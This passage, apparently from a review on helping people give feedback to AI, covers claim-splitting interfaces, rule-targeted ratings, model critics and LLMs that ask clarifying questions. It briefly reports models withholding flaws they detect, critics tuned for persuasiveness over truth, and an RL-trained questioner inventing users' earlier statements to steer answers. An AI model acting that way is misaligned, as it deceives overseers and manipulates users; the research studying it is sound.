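A better interface could resolve only some of the disagreements in the recorded discussions. According to Baig and colleagues, 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, 6% because both researchers found the text confusing, and 9% because one of them didn't know about earlier research. Clearer presentation or a well-chosen reference might settle these. No layout will eliminate the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

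### Splitting answers into claims

Someone comparing two long replies has to remember the first while reading the second, and work out which parts correspond. DxHF (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an interface designed to reduce misreading by doing some of this work for them.

GPT-4 first splits each sentence in the two replies into claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original words where possible. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about acting, writing and directing. Another model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines labelled with keywords join similar claims across the replies. When respondents point at a claim, the interface highlights its counterpart and the original passage. They can also read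 the two replies in full instead.

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 people online. Each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display, choosing the more helpful reply each time. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the preference recorded in a public dataset from Anthropic.

| | Plain display | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Extra time per comparison | – | 18 seconds |

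The difference in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out answers from people who were completely certain. If both replies are equally likely to be the recorded favourite, a plain answer that is right 61.6% of the time carries about 0.04 bit of information, and a DxHF answer that is right 66.3% of the time carries about 0.08, twice as much. DxHF takes 18 seconds longer per answer, so it gives more information per second whenever a plain comparison takes longer than 18 seconds, as it usually will with two replies of several sentences each.

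This calculation treats the recorded preference as correct, but that preference is only what other people chose, so DxHF may simply have brought respondents closer to the common view. The study also used only ten pairs of replies. It excluded short replies, pairs of very different lengths and topics that needed special knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about the technical answers that people find hardest to judge.

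A second study with 36 people tested versions with one feature removed. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. These differences are small given nine comparisons per person, but participants rated the full version as the most useful.

Participants in the main study liked DxHF for complicated questions. For simple ones, several found the plain display quicker and the extra information distracting. Shi and colleagues say the interface is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. Each claim in a reply can be fine on its own even if the reply reads like a list or never gets to the point.

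The researchers' simulations suggest another limit to splitting replies into separate claims. They used a language model to score whole replies or separate claims, then added varying amounts of randomness to its choices. Splitting the replies helped most when the choices were very random. The benefit levelled off as the choices became more consistent, because the simulated judge gave every claim equal importance. A person can decide that one dangerous instruction outweighs ten correct facts, but they have to make that judgment themselves when using the interface.

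### Asking about one rule at a time

Even when replies are displayed clearly, "Which reply is better?" requires people to combine every good and bad quality into one choice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, asked narrower questions when they trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. They wrote 23 short rules that each made sense alone, including rules against making threats, offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings.

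In one task, people saw a single rule, tried to get the chatbot, Sparrow, to break it, and then said whether it had. A reward model learned to predict these answers from the conversation and the text of the rule. In another task, people chose the best of several replies, and their choices were used to train separate models of what people preferred. Sparrow then learned to score well on both kinds of model. Asking about one rule at a time let the developers see which rules caused trouble and ask people to concentrate on them.

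After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations designed to make it do so. The baseline versions broke it more often, and people also preferred Sparrow's replies. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking about separate rules, because Sparrow's training differed in other ways too. The person who tried to make Sparrow break each rule also judged whether it had, which could have influenced the judgment.

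Narrower questions didn't remove all disagreement. Some rules were ambiguous, and raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether a statement was true. For factual questions, Sparrow searched the web and displayed an excerpt beside its answer so that people could check a claim without doing their own research. Raters judged the answer both plausible and supported by the excerpt 78% of the time.

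Some faults show up only across many conversations. Glaese and colleagues found that their training made Sparrow follow its rules more closely but could worsen biases across many answers. If a chatbot usually assumes that doctors are men, a rater asked about stereotypes may find each conversation harmless.

### Marking the error

Rating a long answer as bad doesn't identify which sentence to change. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked whether water boils faster at high altitude. The model replies that it takes longer, which is wrong, and then explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is right. A reward model trained on comparisons might give the whole reply −0.35. Separate reward models could give the first sentence −0.5 for accuracy and the second +0.5, so training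 would discourage only the false sentence.

To train such models, the researchers asked people to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; sentences with facts that were wrong or that they couldn't verify; and whole answers that left out important information. Each kind of error had its own reward model. The system's total reward was a weighted sum of the three models' outputs, and developers could change the weights for users who wanted, say, fuller answers.

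Two workers marking the same answer rarely selected exactly the same words. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim, so the researchers used whole sentences as the unit for marking factual errors. Workers agreed more on each kind of error than on which of two answers was better, probably because they had a definition to apply to each error.

The extra detail didn't take longer to collect. Workers spent about six minutes per question whether they marked the errors in one answer and wrote a corrected version, or compared four answers in all six possible pairs. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. The model trained on the detailed feedback did better on all three kinds of error, in both human and automatic evaluations.

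Wu and colleagues used a separate experiment on toxic language to test the value of locating a fault. A widely used toxicity detector replaced the human raters. One system received a score for its whole text, and another received a score after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the text's toxicity. Suppose the detector gives the text so far a toxicity of 0.1 after the second sentence and 0.6 after both the third and the fourth. The third sentence then earns −0.5 and the fourth earns 0, so the scores show which sentence raised the toxicity. The most toxic of four outputs had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on whole-text scores and 0.081 after training on sentence scores. The system scored by sentence also learned faster and wrote more fluently.

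These results don't mean people should always mark errors. A list of three error types covering accuracy, relevance and completeness gives people no way to mark an answer as patronising. The separate rewards can also conflict, since adding detail may make an answer more complete but less relevant. Someone still has to choose how much weight each reward gets, and asking people to compare answers overall is one way to find out what weights they think are right.

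### Asking for the reason

Asking respondents what decided their choice also makes a comparison more informative. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, did this with imaginary mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, weight and smell. People said which mushroom of a pair they preferred, compared the two on each feature, and described in words which features mattered.

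The method also learns from what people leave out. Suppose someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy brown one and mentions only colour. The method assumes that weight didn't matter, so the person should also prefer a heavy green mushroom to a light brown one. It adds this as a new label without asking. If five features differ and the person mentions none of them, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep their values, so a single answer can provide up to 32 labels, 31 of them inferred.

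Peng and colleagues tested this with 36 people, 12 for each of three kinds of query. Everyone learned a scoring rule for tasty mushrooms and used it to answer 30 questions. With the same number of pairs, the fullest kind of query, which combined comparisons, features and reasons, produced more accurate rewards than plain comparisons. The advantage was largest when only a few features affected the score, which is consistent with the calculation.

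The researchers conclude that giving reasons takes little extra effort. People who gave reasons did not take significantly longer, and were not significantly more frustrated, than those who only compared mushrooms. But people who compared every feature without giving reasons did take longer, and they found it harder to describe their preferences. This is odd, because the fullest version asked for the same comparisons plus a description. With 12 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference in effort.

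A more serious problem is that people may leave out a feature because they forgot about it. Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot allowed for the possibility that its teacher might have neglected the distance to the laptop, and asked about it. Peng and colleagues' system would have treated the omission as evidence that the laptop was irrelevant and created dozens of labels accordingly. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study were less likely to forget a feature because they had the scoring rule in front of them. People describing their own tastes or judging an unfamiliar answer would not have that reminder.

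### Letting a model point out flaws

All these questions help people describe a fault they have already noticed. A language model can also look for faults and report them to the respondent. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to write short criticisms of summaries, for example that a summary left out an important point, and showed the criticisms to people looking for flaws.

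People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The criticisms also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead. This test is important because, as Wen and colleagues point out, most research on helping evaluators doesn't include subtle errors designed to escape notice.

OpenAI later built a code critic called CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). For training material, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it. The developers could then check the critic's comments against known bugs. People compared different criticisms of the same code, and OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT on their choices.

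On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. But CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

False alarms matter because sound answers usually outnumber faulty ones. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug. A reviewer working alone catches 8 of them and wrongly approves the other 12. A critic flags 16 of the faulty programs, but also 24 of the 80 sound ones. If the reviewer believes every warning, 4 faulty programs pass and 24 sound ones fail, which makes 28 wrong labels instead of 12. If the reviewer checks each warning and rejects 20 of the 24 false ones, only 8 labels are wrong. When the reviewer checks its warnings,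 the critic helps because checking a particular line is easier than searching a whole program.

### When the helper is wrong

The main objection to using a model as a helper is that it may have the same faults as the model under review. If developers train a critic on people's opinions of its criticisms, it may learn to write convincing criticisms whether or not they are true. Planted bugs reduce this risk because the grader knows where the fault is. Developers can't do the same for a research proposal when nobody is sure what is wrong with it.

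To test how well current models judge such work, Baig and colleagues asked 19 models, released between late 2025 and August 2026, to choose between the proposals in their benchmark. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The others did no better than chance, including some of the strongest at other kinds of work. More time to reason helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

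Models also had biases that could mislead someone relying on them. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question.

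Misreading alone caused 17% of the experts' disagreements, and a model that can't tell which proposal is better might still help by pointing out a sentence that one researcher overlooked. The researcher can check that sentence in seconds, but would find it much harder to check a model's verdict that one proposal is more important than another. A helper that gives specific, verifiable comments is therefore safer than one that recommends an answer.

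Specific comments can also mislead by omission. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models can detect flaws that their critiques leave out. DxHF has a similar weakness, because a model decides which claims to show in pale grey. If the model rates a false claim as unimportant, people may skip it and miss the error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model could introduce its own bias. To limit this, they keep the claims close to the original wording and in the original order, and let people read the full text at any time.

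Testing a helper on artificial faults can also overstate how well it finds natural ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector did little better than guessing on the programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF experiment. CriticGPT is more encouraging, since it learned largely from planted bugs and still found natural ones.

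Some help doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Chandna and colleagues note that people in an earlier experiment on the same kind of reading task had a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the passage. Such a tool would expose an invented quotation immediately, but not a real one taken out of context. Running a program on difficult inputs is a similar check, and would have caught many of the faulty programs that passed people's own simple tests.

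Shi suggests that future interfaces could have models summarise long outputs, mark possible problems and display the steps of a system's reasoning. With each of these, people would read less and have to rely more on whoever chose what to show them. They might also check less of the answer themselves, as people sometimes do after answering an assistant's clarifying questions. One participant in the DxHF study preferred DxHF's detailed analysis but saw a risk of never reading the text as a whole.

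## Language models that interview the user

A language model can ask people what they want before it produces anything, whereas people can rate or compare outputs only after the outputs exist. The model can also base each question on earlier replies and accept replies in ordinary language.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested having a language model interview the user as an alternative to written instructions, which tend to leave gaps. Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve. Examples can leave gaps too, since showing the system a few tennis articles the person liked doesn't settle whether they would also enjoy a satire about tennis.

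The researchers judge any way of specifying a task by its effort and its accuracy. If s is everything the person tells the system, the best method has the lowest average value of

α × C(s) + β × A(s)

C(s) is the person's effort, such as the number of words they type. A(s) is the gap between the system's predictions and the choices the person would make. The weights α and β set how much extra effort a gain in accuracy is worth. Li and colleagues gave everyone five minutes and compared accuracy, so they didn't have to choose these weights.

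GPT-4 conducted the interviews. After each answer, it had to write the question that would reveal the most beyond what the person had already said. The researchers tried three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Open | What hobbies do you enjoy in your free time, and why? |
| Yes-or-no | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? |
| Invented example | Would you read this article on fusion cuisine? |

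People could add as much detail as they liked to any answer. GPT-4 then read the whole transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say "yes" to each of several new cases. The person judged the same cases. If GPT-4 had estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. None of these has a single right answer that GPT-4 could have learned in training.

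### What each answer rules out

One participant judged four email addresses that GPT-4 had invented. If their answers were consistent, each one ruled out some possible rules:

| Features of the address | Accept it? | What the answer rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and plus sign in the name, ending in .co.uk | No | Accepting every address that has an @ sign |
| Underscore, hyphen and digits in the name | Yes | A ban on any of these in the name |
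| Subdomain (an extra part after the @ sign) | Yes | A ban on subdomains |
| Full stop in the name, digits and a hyphen after the @ sign | Yes | A ban on full stops in the name |

Given the last answer, the full stop can't have been the problem in the first example, so the participant probably objected to the plus sign or the ending. The interviewer would need another example to find out which. GPT-4 asked another participant directly about subdomains and special characters. That person allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs, so one answer settled what four examples had left open. A direct question works only if the person already has a view on plus signs, but anyone can look at an address and say whether it seems wrong.

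The interviews about stealing bread show why it helps to let people add detail. One participant approved of stealing to feed a starving child, so they didn't think stealing was always wrong. The same person disapproved when the thief could afford the bread but the shop was closed, and explained that the theft would damage the shop. This explanation provides information about how the participant might judge other break-ins not covered by the questions, which a plain "no" would not have provided.

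### Interviews compared with written instructions

For comparison, 86 participants each wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and GPT-4 based its predictions on that paragraph. Another 61 spent the time judging real articles from a news collection.

GPT-4's predictions were better after the interviews than with no information about the person on all three subjects, though for email addresses only the invented examples made a significant difference. Li and colleagues report that interviews beat written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons of final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also included how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions were the most dependable. They beat written instructions on every subject, although the difference for stealing bread was not statistically significant. For articles, the interviews also clearly beat asking people to judge real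 articles.

Six out of ten is a modest success, but the interviews took no more mental effort than writing, and participants often found yes-or-no questions and examples easier. All the participants were English speakers in the United States, and each combination of method and subject had only 19 to 31 participants.

People who wrote instructions overestimated how much they had covered. Those describing their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. Among those describing their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Written instructions about email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no instructions at all. The difference may be chance, but some people wrote rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu.

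### When a question is worth asking

Li and colleagues' interviewer kept asking questions until the five minutes ran out, but an assistant that has been given a task must decide whether to ask a clarifying question. A clarifying question is one about an incomplete request, asked before acting on it. It takes up the user's time, and the answer may not change what the assistant does.

A question's value of information is the expected improvement in the assistant's action once it has the answer, less the cost of asking:

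value of information = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now − cost of asking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight for Friday without mentioning a time or a seat. On a scale where a perfect booking is worth 10, the assistant considers two questions:

| | Morning or evening flight? | Aisle or window seat? |
|---|---|---|
| What the user probably wants | Morning 60%, evening 40% | Aisle 50%, window 50% |
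| Worth of a right guess, a wrong guess | 10, 2 | 10, 9.5 |
| Expected result without asking | 6.8 | 9.75 |
| Expected result after the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Improvement | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| Cost of asking | 1 | 1 |
| Value of information | 2.2 | −0.75 |
| Information gain | 0.97 bit | 1 bit |

The assistant should ask about the time and guess the seat, because a wrong guess about the time would matter more. If it chose questions by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues' robots do, it would ask about the seat first, because it is least certain about the seat and information gain doesn't measure how much a wrong guess would matter.

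The calculation changes if the user can correct the booking for free, so that a correction subtracts only 1 for the trouble of replying, as before. If the assistant books the morning flight without asking, there is a 40% chance that the user will have to correct it, so the expected result is 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, compared with 10 − 1 = 9 for asking first. Asking is better only if a correction subtracts more than 2.5, as it would with a non-refundable ticket.

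An assistant can estimate what the user probably wants, but it also needs numbers for how bad a mistake would be and how much the user minds being interrupted. Three papers from 2026 take different approaches to getting these numbers.

### Learning from other people's preferences

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two people who ask how to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and clinical evidence, while a patient wants simple advice in plain language. Neither is likely to say so unprompted, and the assistant can ask only a few questions. Most of the questions it could ask are about things the person doesn't care about. In the paper's tests, each task had 15 criteria to ask about, and users cared about two to four of them on average.

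CAPE, a method published in February, first learns which preferences tend to go together from other users' complete preference lists. Suppose 30% of all users want formal definitions, but the figure is 70% among those who dislike a conversational tone. Once a new user rejects a conversational tone, the system can raise its estimate for formal definitions from 30% to 70% without asking. It updates its estimates by Bayes' rule after each answer and picks the next question either by information gain or by choosing the criterion with the most uncertain estimate. After five questions, a language model writes a reply to fit the predicted preferences.

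In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving, and CAPE asks both about conversational tone. It next asks the first user, who strongly wants that tone, about humour, and the second, who strongly rejects it, about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found all three of each user's preferences. A model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

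Bose and colleagues tested the method on medical, mathematical, social and everyday reasoning questions. They scored replies from 0, for a reply written without any information about the user, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The averages over the four subjects were:

| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained language model chooses the questions | 5 | 25.3 |
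| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Assume the user has average preferences | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

The third row shows how much of the score came from knowing about other people. A system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences beat reinforcement learning on three of the four subjects. Asking CAPE's five questions raised the score by only about 5 points. Choosing the questions carefully mattered even less. With the same knowledge of which preferences go together, five adaptive questions worked about as well as six random ones.

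An average is least useful to people with unusual tastes, who would benefit most from being asked. Bose and colleagues also warn that correlations learned from a population can reflect its social biases, so a system might rely on a stereotype about a person instead of asking.

### Asking only when the answer would change the action

CAPE always asks five questions. In September, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, described a system that decides each time whether to ask. It needs no special training and repeats four steps:

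1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. It drafts possible actions and scores each one against every interpretation.
3. It drafts several questions, simulates the user's answers under the different interpretations, and estimates how much better it could act after each answer.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now, after subtracting costs, and otherwise acts.

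The researchers first tested the system, REVOIR, on ambiguous factual questions. They compared it with one alternative that chose clarifying questions by information gain and another that kept asking until its confidence about the user's meaning was high enough. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, both alternatives answered about as correctly as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

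In a comparison using a smaller model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Every other method needed more. Giving a model more time to reason didn't produce similar judgement. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it spent the extra reasoning on its answer rather than on whether it needed more information.

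In the second test, an assistant planned and cooked meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. The test imposed almost no penalty for asking, so REVOIR stopped mostly because it expected no benefit from the answers.

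These figures come from a version of REVOIR that was given examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as always asking, but with one-eleventh of the questions. As with CAPE, the advantage over asking many questions came from information about what other people tend to want.

Like Bıyık and colleagues' robots, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early.

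### Practising on hidden details

REVOIR calculates a question's value during the conversation, which takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask valuable questions without this calculation.

The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs and split each one into individual details. They removed between 1 and 15 of these and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what the model asked about. The model then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered, so a model that recovered four out of six got 0.67.

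Some simulated users answered every question, while others could lose patience and stop. The chance that an impatient user would answer no more than b of B questions was (b/B)^1.5. If the model could ask ten questions, 35% of these users would answer five or fewer, and 15% would answer all ten. The researchers expected that training with impatient users would teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first.

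Training with patient users raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2% when a patient user answered every question. The trained model did no better than the original when neither could ask anything, so it had learned to ask better questions. Training with impatient users had no clear advantage, even when impatient users gave the answers. In that case, the model trained with them recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users.

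The researchers therefore chose the model trained with patient users for their preregistered experiment with real people, published in October. Each of 76 participants completed six rounds, three with the trained model and three with the original. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
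|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Minutes | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the questions brought the result to the original description and photograph, as measured by a similarity model. The trained model did significantly better on both. Its advantage was clear when participants answered three to five questions but undetectable when they answered none or one.

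The trained model asked longer questions and got longer answers, so participants were interrupted less often but had more to read and write. The experiment didn't measure whether they found this easier or liked the images more. Participants could see the photograph throughout, so they always knew the right answer, whereas someone asking for a picture to hang on a wall may not have decided what should be in it.

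### Asking about attributes or showing items

An assistant that recommends films can ask which genre someone likes, or offer two films and ask which they would rather watch. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, call the first an attribute question and the second an item question. They surveyed 328 people, asking them to choose between the two in eight scripted conversations, where the requests ranged from vague to well-defined.

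Most people preferred attribute questions when the user's needs were vague. As the needs became more specific, more people chose item questions, which eventually became more popular than attribute questions. Only 21% thought attribute questions were enough in every situation, and only 25% thought item questions were.

The researchers also had people label film conversations. In one, the assistant first asks what kinds of films the user enjoys. The user wants something light-hearted and mentions *What We Do in the Shadows*. The assistant offers a choice between that film and *Jojo Rabbit*, learns that the user likes the director, Taika Waititi, and recommends another of his films, *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*. Across all conversations, the most common label for a question was a mixture of both kinds, at 47%.

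The survey recorded which questions people liked in someone else's conversation, but didn't test whether those questions led to better recommendations. The labellers also disagreed about when the assistant needed to ask. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.24 on whether a turn called for a question about preferences and 0.53 on which kind of question it should be.

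Questions about attributes help people with vague needs only when they understand the attribute. Nearly everyone knows whether they want a comedy, but a first-time buyer of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (how deep the grooves in the sole are), so asking which depth they want won't help.

### Preferences that form during the interview

The hiking boots example comes from *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), which argues that an assistant often has to help people form a preference before it can learn it. The paper divides features into three groups. People can state a preference about price or size straight away. For the neckline of a sweater, they may need to see examples. For a choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, they may need an explanation.

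Researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer each question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature could be obvious to one person and unfamiliar to another, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of features to explain.

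The researchers then built a shopping test with simulated users who could answer only once the assistant had given the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led users to the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew their full preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation with one of these users. None of the five models exceeded 56% on clothes, films or books. The models could find suitable items but taught users too little for them to recognise the best one.

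Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, found a similar effect with 12 people who used an AI system to create small apps for learning, writing and planning. The system added marks to the apps in the form of questions, alternatives or gaps to fill. Participants rated 169 of the preferences that came up, and said 63% had emerged when they saw the mark, while the rest were already on their minds. Responses varied more from person to person than from task to task.

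For these people, an interview helps form preferences as well as reveal them. This is a problem for the value-of-information calculation, which assumes that the user already has an answer. Asking a beginner about lug depth is worth little, but explaining it first might make the same question worth a lot. A system that considers only questions will never evaluate that option.

A newly formed preference is also hard to tell from a guess. Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference as a success, but people often feel obliged to write something after reading an explanation. Asking the question again later or in different words, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for RLHF, would help distinguish the two.

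### How far simulated users can be trusted

CAPE and REVOIR have been tested only on simulated users, which are language models that play a person with a given set of preferences. The shopping test in the hiking-boot study also uses them. Simulated users are cheap, and researchers can easily check what a system has learned because they know the exact preferences each one was given. But real people forget things, contradict themselves and change their minds.

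*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. It scored each model on how closely its behaviour and ratings matched people's. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the relevant details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course when the assistant made a mistake instead of complaining. As a result, assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave higher ratings. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except in OpenAI's GPT series. The comparison probably understates the gap between simulated and real customers,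 because the people were also playing a role from written instructions and were not dealing with flights of their own.

These faults matter when researchers test questions, because a simulated user who offers every detail at once makes questions look unnecessary, and one who can answer anything makes every question look productive. A simulated user's approval is also an unreliable measure of an assistant's work. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user requested a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. It expressed about equal satisfaction with an assistant that delivered the image files and one that delivered only prompts for making them.

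Other studies give mixed evidence on how closely simulated users match real people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people and simulated customers showed smaller differences between groups, but also a study in which people and their simulated counterparts responded similarly to changes. Li and colleagues found that simulated people ranked the questioning methods in much the same order as real people for the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not for the one about stealing bread.

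Both research teams took some precautions with their simulated users. Bose and colleagues told theirs to answer briefly and volunteer nothing, and took their simulation method from an earlier benchmark that included checks against human judgements. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to check 89 of their simulator's decisions to accept or reject an answer, and the people agreed with 72. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that REVOIR still worked when simulated users were inattentive.

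The image experiment is the best evidence that practice with simulated users can be useful, because the improvement carried over to real people. It also exposed a mistake in the simulation. When the trained model could decide when to stop, it asked simulated users more questions than the original did, but real people answered fewer. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The impatient simulated users stopped at random, which may be why training with them didn't help.

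### Whether the questions lead people

An interviewer that helps people form preferences may also push them toward particular ones. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the final judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written instructions. The share who said yes to each test case was about the same in both groups, so the interviews had no obvious overall effect. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out, such as one person becoming stricter about stealing bread and another more lenient.

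Participants could also look back at their interview while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said, but couldn't verify that participants did so. Someone who tries to stay consistent with an earlier answer is easier to predict, even if the answer was a guess.

The app study shows how hard it is to separate helping users from leading them. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the original app if they hadn't seen the alternatives. The marks may have shown this participant a better option, or they may have created the dissatisfaction. Participants acted on 50% of the more prominent marks and 37% of the less prominent ones, so a designer who wants people to consider a particular change can make its mark more prominent.

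Training can unintentionally teach a system to steer people's answers. When Bose and colleagues tried a more talkative simulated user, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user went along with them. This is a simple case of the problem Armstrong and colleagues describe, where a learner gains by influencing the answers that define its objective. The image model had less opportunity to do this because its reward depended on details the researchers had fixed before the conversation. That protection isn't available when people are still working out what they want.

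## How answering questions changes what people check

Clarifying questions can also change how people treat the answer that follows. Someone who has just told an assistant what they want may read its recommendation less carefully, even though it can still be wrong about something else. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment and planning a night in New York.

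Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before they saw a recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Each person made three decisions, with a list of requirements beside the chat. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

### A lock that arrives too late

In one scenario, the participant has to buy a smart lock with a keypad and have it installed within a week. A neighbour must be able to get in every day from the 12th to the 22nd to look after a cat. The assistant might ask whether the participant would rather install the lock themselves or pay someone to do it, though either choice can meet the deadline.

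Suppose the participant chooses to install it. In the faulty version of the answer, the paragraph on installation recommends this, at no charge, but then mentions that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. The recommendation follows the participant's preference but misses the deadline by a week, which anyone can see by comparing the paragraph with the list of requirements.

Every scenario had three parts like this, and the assistant asked about only two of them, so the fault could also be in the third. For example, the assistant might ask about the lock and its installation, then recommend a seven-day access schedule that would lock the neighbour out for the last four visits.

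Participants could accept the answer or select paragraphs and write a request for changes. Zheng and colleagues used broken requirements because other kinds of error were too hard to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a statement that contradicted its source.

### Faster reading, more acceptance

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52% against 39%), but also more of the correct ones (76% against 61%), so the gap between the two acceptance rates was about the same in both groups. By this measure, the questions made people more willing to accept any answer, but no worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

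The location of the fault made a big difference:

| Faulty answers | No questions | Questions, fault in a part they didn't cover | Questions, fault in a part they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted the answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Participant described the fault in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Participant later reported having noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant for the first two rows but not the third. When the fault was in a part that no question had covered, people who had answered questions did about as well as those who had answered none, although they spent less time reading. If haste were the only effect, they would have missed more faults in every part.

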